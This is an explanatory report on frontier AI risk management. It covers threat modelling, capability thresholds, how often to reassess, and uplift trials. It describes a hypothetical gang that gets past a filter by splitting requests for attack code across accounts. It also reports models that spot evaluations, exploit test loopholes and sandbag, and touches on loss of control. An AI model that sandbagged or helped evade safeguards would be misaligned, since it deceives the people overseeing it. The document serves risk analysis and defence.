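# Iterative Risk Management for Frontier AI: Identifying Threats, Responding and Revising

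## What a risk-management cycle is and who takes part in it

A risk-management cycle is a repeated process of identifying threats, responding to them, and revising the rules in light of what happened. Governments and developers (companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) use these cycles to manage the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

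A general-purpose model can write software, explain a biology paper and draft a letter, so its developer cannot list beforehand everything that people will do with it, nor wait until the list is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A risk-management cycle lets people act on incomplete evidence and correct the action later. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a company assesses and handles severe risks. Most such efforts were still voluntary at the time of the report.

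### The basic terms

Which models count as "frontier" changes as better ones appear, so a model that qualifies this spring may be ordinary by winter. The other terms are easier to understand with the example of a town beside a river.

A threat is anything that could cause harm, such as the town's river after heavy rain. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If a flood comes one year in fifty and ruins forty houses, the town loses an average of four-fifths of a house a year. A threshold is a level, agreed in advance, at which a stated response is due. For example, the town closes the low road when the water reaches a painted mark on the bridge. A response is anything done to lower the risk, from closing the road to building a wall. Residual risk is what remains after the response. If the wall holds back four metres of water, the residual risk includes any flood higher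 than that.

*Risk management* (2018), the general standard ISO 31000 from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk more widely, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", including good effects. This definition suits a company planning its own affairs better than it suits frontier AI, because an AI developer could meet all its own objectives while strangers bear the harm. ISO does tell organisations to take the views of affected people into account, but defining risk in terms of harm makes harm to those people harder to overlook.

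Developers cannot measure the future harm from a model, so they mostly set thresholds on what it can do and treat capability as a stand-in for risk. Similarly, a town at risk of flooding watches the height of the water because it cannot measure next week's damage.

### How each step supplies the next

The cycle starts with a threat model, a written account of who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps, and what the AI would contribute. Evaluators use it to decide what to test. If one step is turning a published software flaw into a working attack, for example, they run a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do that. How the score compares with the threshold determines the response. Once the response is in place with real users, its success or failure is evidence about all the earlier stages. The developer makes revisions based on that evidence, and the next round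 begins from the revised version.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Developers cannot measure that probability directly, so the framework translates it into two measurable indicators: a risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a control indicator, such as how often a safeguard works. Any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third, so a developer can work out how much control it needs from its tolerance and its model's score. Under the framework, a developer that cannot reach that level of control must put development on hold until it can.

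Suppose, for example, that a model at the threshold, with no safeguards, would give criminals a 20% chance a year of a successful attack, and that the tolerance is 2%. The safeguards must then stop nine attacks in ten. A safeguard that blocks nine *requests* in ten falls well short, because a criminal who makes ten independent tries has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through.

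Arriving at the 20% figure is harder. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts on which tasks a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to the odds that a crime group gets malware into a large listed company. This relies on informed judgement, which is probably the best available. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

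What happens after release can show which part of the chain was wrong:

- Harm came by a route that nobody had written down. The threat model was incomplete.
- Harm came by a known route, from a model that had scored below the threshold. Either the test missed the capability or the threshold was too high. Evaluators can separate the two by repeating the test with better tools and more attempts. If the score now passes the threshold, the test was at fault; if it stays below, suspicion falls on the threshold.
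- The model had scored above the threshold, the response was in place, and harm came anyway. The response was too weak, and whoever tested it failed to notice.
- No harm came. This is the hardest result to read, since the response may have worked, or nobody may have tried, or nobody may have been looking.

Developers can revise a risk assessment before any harm occurs. Campos and colleagues want them to run open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of risks to look for. They give the example of long context, the ability to take in a lot of text at once. In a threat model for biological weapons, a developer might assume that the AI can help only through what it learned in training. With long context, it can also help through papers that the user pastes in, so the developer has to redo the assessment. This kind of search seems to be rare. *Evaluating AI Providers'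 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes three basic inputs (which risks exist, what level is acceptable, which mitigations are ready) as underdeveloped across the industry. It reports that developers work from set categories such as cyberattack and lack a process for finding risks outside them.

### One threat, once round

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer's threat model describes a small ransomware gang that locks hospitals' files and demands money to unlock them. The gang has to find a flaw in software that hospitals use, turn the flaw into a working attack, get into a hospital's network, spread through it, and lock the files. The gang is bad at turning flaws into working attacks, so it pays specialists to do it. An AI model that did this step cheaply would remove the gang's main expense.

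So the developer tests that step. Its evaluators take 40 recently published software flaws, give the model an isolated copy of each affected program, and count the working attacks it produces. They set the threshold at 10 beforehand, because the security experts they consulted think the gang could do without its specialists at about that level. A careful developer would set it lower to leave a margin. The model produces 14 working attacks, which is over the threshold.

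The developer must now respond, so it builds a filter that blocks requests for attack code and offers a less restricted version of the model only to security professionals whose identity it has checked. A red team tries 100 times to get attack code past the filter and succeeds twice, which is within the limit of three that the developer had set. The developer records the residual risk that a patient attacker will sometimes get through and that someone may steal a professional's account, then releases the model.

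Seven weeks later, a firm that runs a hospital's network notices an intruder and shuts it out before it can lock any files. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The firm tells the national cybersecurity agency, the agency passes the technical traces to the developer, and the developer matches them to five accounts. The gang had used each account to request one harmless-looking piece of the attack code, then assembled the pieces. Bengio and colleagues list this trick among the known ways to get around safeguards, so the red team should have tried it.

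The fault lay in the test of the response, which covered only single conversations. The threat model described the right gang and the right steps, and the capability evaluation correctly showed that the model could do the work. Nothing suggests that the threshold was wrong. The developer adds split requests to the threat model and to the red team's instructions, and builds a monitor that compares accounts. In the next round, it will also check which of its other safeguards it has tested only on single conversations.

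### What a single approval misses

An alternative to a cycle is a single approval before release, in which someone tests the model, approves it, and doesn't revisit the decision. In the example, that decision would have rested on a result of two successes in a hundred.

An approval covers one version of a model, in one configuration, for the uses the testers considered. Developers keep updating models after release, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training. An unchanged model can also become more capable if someone connects it to tools, such as a program that runs code or searches the web, or lets it use more computing power on each answer. People also put models to new uses. A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and testers cannot try every use in advance.

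The test itself may also be wrong, and I would rank this as the most serious problem if there is no other test.

Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. If a model is approved only once, no later review is scheduled that could reveal it.

Approval before release still matters because a developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a late fix to other models disrupts the people who rely on them. A sensible cycle treats this approval as the first of several decisions. How soon the next one should follow depends on how fast capabilities are rising.

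### Where the cycle comes from

The idea of a repeating cycle comes from manufacturing. Moen and Norman (2010), in *Circling Back*, trace it to the statistician Walter Shewhart, who in 1939 described mass production as specification, production and inspection. Shewhart first drew these steps as a straight line, then as a circle, and compared them to forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and testing the hypothesis. In 1950, W. Edwards Deming took a version to Japan in which a company designs a product, makes it, sells it, tests it in service and starts again. Japanese executives recast this as plan-do-check-act, the form most managers now know.

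Deming disliked the name plan-do-check-act and called it a "corruption" in a 1990 letter, warning that the English word "check" can mean "to hold back". Deming's later version was plan-do-*study*-act. In 1991 Moen and two co-authors added a requirement that the team write down a prediction while planning and then compare the results with it. This carries over well to AI, because an evaluator who has recorded an expected score learns something about the threat model when the actual score differs.

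The factory analogy is limited because a factory can ship some defective goods and learn from the complaints. Nobody should plan to learn about biological weapons that way, so much of the learning has to come from tests before release and from near misses.

General risk management adopted the same structure. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its criteria, assesses the risk, treats it, and monitors and reviews the result, consulting the people concerned throughout. The 2018 edition emphasises repetition more than the 2009 edition did. The standard also describes a smaller loop within the treatment step, in which the organisation applies a measure, assesses whether it works, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation treats the risk further. A third edition is in draft.

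US federal information security has its own sequence of framing, assessing, responding and monitoring. *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies the inputs and outputs of each step. Framing produces, among other things, a list of sources of threat information, which the assessors need. The assessors pass their findings to the people who choose the response. Monitoring is meant to verify that the response is in place, determine whether it still works, and detect changes in the system or its surroundings. The order is flexible, so an organisation facing a new law can go straight from framing to response. Officials decide whether a system may run, first when it starts and then on a continuing basis. NIST has since written a separate AI Risk Management Framework.

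### The four components in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*

Bengio and colleagues divide risk management for general-purpose AI into four components. Risk identification is finding, recognising and describing risks. Risk analysis and evaluation is determining the level of risk and comparing it with set criteria. Risk mitigation is choosing and applying measures to reduce risk. Risk governance connects the other three to an organisation's decisions by settling who is responsible for what and how those people learn of incidents. Bengio and colleagues draw the first three components as a circle with governance at the centre.

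The schemes differ more in vocabulary than in content, as their fit to the three steps shows:

| Scheme | Identify threats | Respond | Revise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO | Scope, context and criteria; risk assessment | Treatment | Monitoring and review |
| NIST | Frame; assess | Respond | Monitor, with feedback to the other steps |
| Bengio and colleagues | Identification; analysis and evaluation | Mitigation | No separate component; governance supplies part of it |
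| Campos and colleagues | Identification; analysis and evaluation | Treatment, including monitoring | No separate component; governance supplies part of it |

The last column is the weakest. After monitoring produces facts, someone still has to change a threshold in response. Bengio and colleagues place continuous monitoring under mitigation and incident reporting under governance, so the information needed for a revision arrives in two places. This is a good practical reason to make revision a separate step with a named person in charge. All of these schemes are still at an early stage of use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which works with five stages from planning to mitigation, describes their application to frontier AI as comparatively limited.

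### Who takes part, and what each can see

Developers see the most at the start of the cycle. They have the training records, test results and usage logs, as well as internal models more capable than any available to the public. They cannot see what happens once an answer leaves their service. In the ransomware example, the developer had the accounts' requests all along but did not know what they meant.

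Governments have police reports and intelligence about who is planning what, and they can compare developers with one another, but they see much less of the testing. Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers' access to information about how companies test and monitor their models as limited, and know of no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure at less than one per billion flight hours, as Campos and colleagues point out.

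Outside evaluators examine the model directly, but usually for a short time and with restricted access. They can notice things that a developer's own staff have come to overlook. If they find nothing, that may be because they had too little access or time.

Deployers are the businesses that build a model into a product. They know which tools the model has and what customers ask of it, which helps in checking whether the threat model is still accurate. They rarely know how the developer tested the model.

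The people harmed often see the harm before anyone else, but they may not know that an AI model was involved. Many have no dealings with the developer. Someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image never signed up for the service that made it, so they have no obvious place to report it. The hospital's network firm, by contrast, could call an agency that knew which developer to ask.

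## Deciding how often to reassess and how much margin to leave

After each round of the cycle, a developer has to set a date for the next. If it waits too long, its models may pass a dangerous level of capability between assessments, but if it reassesses every week, its evaluators never have time to improve their tests. A short calculation narrows the choice, but it requires an estimate of how fast capabilities are growing.

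### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. Its staff then run a model on the same tasks, fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human times, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

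In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, and the pace has risen since. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They also find that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier METR update, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but the November estimate shows no sign of one yet.

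### Growth between two reviews

If capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) between reviews held *t* months apart. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between annual reviews.

| Time between reviews | Growth if *d* is 7 months (March 2025) | Growth if *d* is 3.6 months (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| Six months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
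| Three months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| One month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |

A quarterly review now covers as much growth as a six-month review did at the earlier pace, so a team that has kept the same schedule since March 2025 is reviewing half as often relative to that growth.

Frequent reviews can miss large cumulative changes. At monthly intervals, each new model is only about a fifth better than the last, so a team that compares each model with its predecessor may approve twelve small steps that amount to a tenfold rise over a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk grows unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. Comparing every model with the same fixed threshold avoids this problem.

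### Where to put the trigger

A developer cannot respond on the day it finds a problem. It has to build a safeguard, test it and switch it on, and the time this takes is the response lag, *L*. The worst case is a model that scores just under the alarm level on the day of a review. Nobody looks again for *t* months, and after that the developer needs another *L* months before its response works. Capability has then grown by 2^((t+L)/d). To stay below the dangerous level throughout, the developer has to begin its response at

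trigger = threshold ÷ 2^((t + L)/d)

Suppose a threat model puts the danger at a time horizon of 100 hours, the developer reviews its models every six months, and a safeguard takes two months to get working. The time horizon would double 2.2 times in those eight months, growing about 4.7-fold, so the trigger should be set near 21 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would have been 45 hours. On these figures, a model at 21 hours could reach 100 in eight months, though a manager may well protest that it is nowhere near that level.

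Because *t* and *L* enter the formula as a sum, a month saved on either has the same value:

| Time between reviews | Trigger with a two-month lag | Trigger with a response ready in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 7 hours | 10 hours |
| Six months | 21 hours | 31 hours |
| Three months | 38 hours | 56 hours |
| One month | 56 hours | 82 hours |

A developer that reviews quarterly and has already built its safeguards can wait as long as one that reviews monthly but starts building them only after a warning. The first approach probably costs less, since the developer will need the safeguards soon anyway.

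Rearranging the same formula gives the longest interval a developer can leave between reviews: *t* = *d* × log₂(threshold ÷ present level) − *L*. A model at 27 hours is 1.9 doublings, or 6.8 months, short of the 100-hour threshold. Subtracting the two-month lag leaves less than five months until the next review, so a six-monthly schedule is too slow.

Testing also takes time. METR's staff run a model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, then check for cheating and repair broken tasks. They estimate that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Two weeks of further growth adds about 9%, which lowers the trigger in the example from 21 hours to a little under 20.

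Companies have referred to a margin without giving its size. Google DeepMind's framework mentions a "safety buffer" and allows for more frequent tests, or a different alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer inadequate. Those are the right two things to adjust, but as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, the company does not describe the buffer or what determines how often it tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Outsiders cannot check either margin, but they could at least debate a developer's values for *d*, *t* and *L* if it published them.

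### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

A time horizon on software tasks is a proxy for capability, not danger, and nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 100 hours or any other length. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal steps of improvement, so "capability doubled" would have no clear meaning.

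Some data support Lewis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to regular, which is somewhat reassuring for a threshold in the tens of hours.

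A developer should apply the formula to whatever test the threat model requires and estimate *d* from that test's own history. In the ransomware example, the evaluators counted working attacks on 40 software flaws. That count suits the formula poorly, because a model that has reached 14 cannot double its score twice. A better measure is the time a specialist would need to exploit the hardest flaw the model can exploit, which has no such ceiling. Until a developer has its own test history, 3.6 months is a reasonable estimate of *d* for hacking but a much less reliable one for biology.

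Benchmarks may also overstate how well models do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how staff inside OpenAI and Google use AI, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. In one of the tasks requiring judgment in METR's own November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results suggest that a trigger based on software tasks will come too early for harms that require long, messy projects. They are less reassuring about hacking, because success at hacking, like success on a benchmark, can be checked at once.

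Progress can also jump. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, a model released 2.5 months after the previous leader raised it from about 5 hours to about 12. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If the estimate is right, though, the horizon grew 2.4-fold in 2.5 months, while a 3.6-month doubling time would give 1.6-fold growth. A developer that wants room for another surprise of that size should divide its trigger by a further 1.5, the ratio of the two.

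The doubling time is uncertain and may still be falling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up that company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot assess the estimate properly. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the trigger in the example would fall from 21 hours to under 5. Every review should therefore re-estimate *d* before using it.

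Tests that understate a model's abilities are the most worrying source of error, because they make a developer feel safe. This can happen when evaluators give the model poor tools or too few attempts. Bengio and colleagues also describe "sandbagging", in which models perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Researchers have observed this in experiments. Measurements are imprecise even without these problems. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

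If a test understates a model's ability by a factor *k*, the developer loses *d* × log₂*k* months of warning. For a factor of 2.3, the loss is 4.3 months, more than half of the eight in the example. Part of the error cancels if the developer set its threshold with the same tasks and human times, but none of it cancels if experts set the threshold by thinking about real attacks.

Dividing the example's trigger by 1.5 to allow for jumps and by 2 to allow for understated scores lowers it to about 7 hours. Public models passed that level some time ago, so the developer should already have its response to a threat like this one in place and does not need a more precise trigger.

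### Calendar dates and events

A developer can reassess on fixed dates or in response to events. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to a Risk Report every three to six months. At the current pace, that means growth of 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold between reports. Google DeepMind relies more on events. It commits to an assessment when it first deploys a new frontier model externally, or when a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

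| Trigger | What it catches | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | Slow accumulation; changes in the world outside, such as a newly active criminal group | A major model can arrive the week after a review |
| New model | The largest single changes | The developer may label a big change a minor update |
| New tools, or more computing power per answer | Gains in a model whose trained parameters have not changed | Customers often add the tools, and the developer may not know |
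| Jump in training compute | Likely gains, before anyone has run a test | Misses gains that come from other techniques |
| Incident or near miss | Faults in the threat model or the safeguards | Comes late, and only if someone reports it |

Reassessing in response to events can catch changes sooner than reassessing on a fixed schedule. The two models in Cotra's example arrived 2.5 months apart, so both could have arrived between two six-monthly reviews. A developer that tests every new model and keeps it from everyone until the response works also needs a smaller margin, because a model in storage doesn't improve. Few developers withhold models from their own staff this strictly, and staff often use a model before the public does.

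If a developer reassesses only when a model gains "meaningful new capabilities", it has to measure the model to know whether a reassessment is due. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues for frequent reassessment at regular intervals, because by the time a developer notices a jump in capabilities, the jump may be too large for the safeguards to handle. Deciding whether a change is meaningful also takes judgment, and an engineer with a launch approaching has a reason to call the change small.

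Training compute is easier to observe, since a developer knows the size of a training run before it starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter to identify models of potential concern, and using capability thresholds to decide which safeguards they need. Compute is also becoming a weaker filter, because developers can now improve results by using more computing power on each answer, without increasing training compute.

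A fixed date doesn't depend on anyone noticing an event, and outsiders can easily see whether a report due in June appeared in June. It is probably best to use both a calendar and events, and to reassess at whichever comes first. The calendar then sets the longest possible interval, which is the *t* to put in the formula, and events can only shorten it. An event need not trigger a full assessment. If a developer gives a model access to a web browser, for example, its evaluators can rerun the tests in which a browser would help and leave the rest for the scheduled date. But someone must be free to do this work, and METR, for one, has limited capacity and skips some releases.

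### Harms that cannot be undone

The most serious objection to managing AI risk by iteration is that it depends on surviving one's mistakes. A company that leaks customer data can fix the fault and do better. But if a model helps someone start a pandemic, or if AI systems permanently escape human control, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson.

If each quarterly round carries a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the total chance over five years is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). In the other 82% of cases, the developer sees twenty clean rounds and may conclude that its methods work, even though a clean record provides very little evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

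One reply is that a developer can leave a margin by stopping well short of the dangerous level and learning from what happens there. This protects against growth, delay and rough measurement, all of which the formula can take into account, but not against a danger that nobody has thought of. The margin also depends on a threshold that no one has been able to check, because checking it directly would mean causing the harm.

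Developers can also learn from near misses. A catastrophe through misuse usually takes many steps, and most people who attempt one fail or get caught at an early step. Each failed attempt shows which steps a model made easier. In the earlier example, the developer learned about split requests from the hospital intruder without any patient being harmed. But developers can learn only from the near misses they detect, and the worst kinds of harm may have too few near misses to learn from.

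Developers can also watch for early indicators. Long before a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it might be able to answer individual questions that arise in such a project, and evaluators can test for this. This is the most useful of the replies because developers can run the tests whenever they need evidence. It fails if models behave differently when tested. A model that could escape control might also be able to recognise an evaluation and underperform in it, so early indicators would be least reliable for the models that most need testing.

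Together these replies answer the objection fairly well for misuse that takes many visible steps, but poorly for loss of control and for any route to disaster that is short or new. In those cases a developer may still revise its theories and tests as often as it likes, but it should not treat release as an experiment. Releasing a model to a small group first, through a service the developer can switch off, lets the developer correct more of its errors.

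The formula yields no safe trigger for open-weight models, because the developer cannot add a safeguard to downloaded copies and the response lag is in effect infinite. Before release, the developer has to estimate instead how capable anyone could ever make the model with better tools and further training, and compare that with the threshold.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Irreversible harms worsen the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Capabilities change from month to month, but evidence about their effects takes much longer to gather, and major legislation typically takes years. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 32-fold during an eighteen-month study. Even if the study's findings are correct, they may describe models that hardly anyone still uses.

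Acting early has drawbacks, because rules are slow to change and can become outdated. Several governance schemes, for example, base their requirements on training compute, which was a better guide when they were drafted than it is now. A weak early measure can also use up money and political goodwill that a better one would need later.

In 2025, multiple developers could not determine from pre-release tests whether their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. This seems right to the extent that the safeguards imposed little burden and could be removed. If a filter refuses some legitimate biologists, the developer can loosen it the following month, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released.

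A response is worthwhile when the probability that it prevents a harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds its total cost, including losses to the users it obstructs. A filter that costs $2 million a quarter and might prevent $500 million of damage is worthwhile if its chance of preventing that damage is above 0.4% a quarter, and evidence far short of proof can justify an estimate that high.

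The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough harm can use it to justify any restriction with almost no evidence. An expiry date limits the damage. The developer or government that adopts a measure on weak evidence writes down what it expects to find and which result would lead it to drop the measure, then lets the measure lapse on a set date unless someone makes the case for it again. At the current pace, even a six-month expiry date leaves time for a threefold change in the models.

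## Identifying threats and measuring whether a model poses them

A safety margin works only for threats that a team has identified and can measure. The team lists the sources of risk, describes who might exploit them, and writes out the steps that lead from the model to the harm. It then picks the step where AI would make the most difference, chooses a test for that step, and records how uncertain the result is.

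### Building a threat model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help criminals extort money from small businesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* outlines this threat. A gang with moderate resources uses AI to collect addresses, write malicious software (malware) and compose convincing messages, which lets it attack and succeed more often.

The team begins with risk sources, which are anything that could cause harm, alone or in combination. These include the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what it is connected to and allowed to do) and the setting where people use it. The ability to write persuasive text is a capability, a tendency to write it for strangers who give weak reasons is a propensity, and access to an email account is an affordance. *Open Problems* finds that companies' safety frameworks concentrate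 on capabilities and propensities. A team that did the same might rate a model that can send ten thousand emails as no riskier than one that can only display text.

Next, the team describes the actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to over six months. The gang in this example has eight members, an informal leader, ordinary computers, $30,000 and three months. Its members understand extortion and can prompt a model but cannot modify one.

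These details affect how evaluators should run the tests. If a model produces working malware in 3% of attempts, five attempts give a 14% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 95%. A gang with three months can easily make a hundred attempts and check which ones work, so a test that allows five would badly understate the threat.

Few developers describe their actors this fully. Zhang looked at the twelve that had published safety frameworks by April 2026. Magic, a company that builds coding models, specifies an attacker with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing power. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all. Two developers can therefore appear to report on the same risk while assuming very different attackers.

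The team can now write the steps from model to harm, with an estimate for each. It needs a baseline without AI, because the gang could already attack without the model. All the figures here are hypothetical:

| Step | Without AI | With the model | Plausible range with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms the gang contacts in a year | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500–6,000 |
| Share where an employee lets the gang in | 2% | 8% | 6–10% |
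| Share of those where the malware gets past the defences | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those that pay | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Firms that pay in a year | 2 | 24 | 9–60 |

The last row is the product of the others, so the steps that rarely succeed leave the most room for improvement. Half the victims already pay, so even perfect negotiation could only double the total, whereas deceiving employees could in principle succeed 50 times as often. The team looks for a step that has room for improvement and that the model could help with. Here it picks writing messages tailored to each firm, which raises the number of firms contacted and the share deceived. The product may overstate the harm, because removing one bottleneck often exposes another. For example, a gang of eight that negotiates with four victims a year might not be able to handle 48.

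The test should measure the marked step. The developer could run an exercise at consenting firms, sending some employees messages that a person wrote with ordinary tools and others messages that the model tailored. This is too slow to repeat for every release, so the developer also needs an automated test, such as software that scores the messages, and evidence that its scores predict how employees respond. Capability evaluations reveal little about some risks, such as discrimination, so the team has to study the model in use instead.

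Finally, the team records its uncertainty. Most of the range from 9 to 60 comes from the number of firms contacted, which varies fourfold, while the share deceived varies less than twofold. The team should therefore next find out how many firms such gangs can contact, which the police may know, rather than run a larger email exercise. *Open Problems* warns that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and appear more precise than it is. It recommends a risk register that lists each risk with the assumptions and methods behind it and a history of changes, so a later reviewer can find which assumption failed.

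Researchers have applied a fuller version of this method to nine cybersecurity risks. They too split representative scenarios into steps and set baselines without AI, then used benchmark scores as proxies for some of the estimates. But the practice is new, and for harms with no precedent, such as loss of control, even the baselines are guesses.

### Ways to find threats

The extortion example started from a threat that people already knew about. Developers have several ways to find others:

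| Method | What it does well | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk catalogues | Remind a team of known risks outside its own field | Anything unpublished, and risks specific to one model's tools and users |
| Expert threat modelling | Explains how a harm would happen and where to interrupt it | Routes that cross between fields or that experts consider too crude |
| Profiles of threat actors | Make assumptions about attackers explicit and comparable | Accidents, loss of control and other harms with no attacker |
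| Open-ended red-teaming | Turns up surprising behaviour in the model itself | Harms that need thousands of users, months of use or skills the testers lack |
| Monitoring of use | Shows what people really do with a model | Harm outside the service, misuse spread over several services, and all use of downloaded copies |

The largest catalogue is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects more than 1,700 risks from published work. A list that long is useful for checking omissions, but it can seem more complete than it is. Databases of past incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most severe. Monitoring depends on what developers and the businesses that use their models choose to record and share, and *Open Problems* describes this information as limited and rarely standardised.

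The most important threats may be ones that nobody has listed, and established industries have methods that help people think of them. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a design with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", and ask what each deviation would cause. For an AI model, "more" might prompt them to ask what happens if ten thousand copies run at once, and "no" what happens if no human reads the output. In another method, analysts start from a harm, such as a regional power cut, and work backwards through its possible causes. *Open Problems* cautions that engineers developed many of these techniques for systems with a definite purpose and predictable behaviour, and that the techniques work less well for a general-purpose model in a competitive market.

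A team can also use a method that ecologists use to count animals to estimate how many threats it has missed. Two groups list threats separately and then compare lists. If one finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the groups have found 36, so about four remain. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because people who read the same papers overlook the same things. The method works better if one group comes from outside the field, such as hospital administrators or fraud investigators.

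### Testing a threat model on people

Many threat models assume that AI would let people do something they couldn't do before. The most direct way to check is an uplift trial, in which researchers give a model to some participants but not others and compare how the two groups do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It tested whether novices could use AI to do the practical work involved in making a virus.

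The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them all a four-hour class in using language models. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

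Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. But participants with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model fitted afterwards estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

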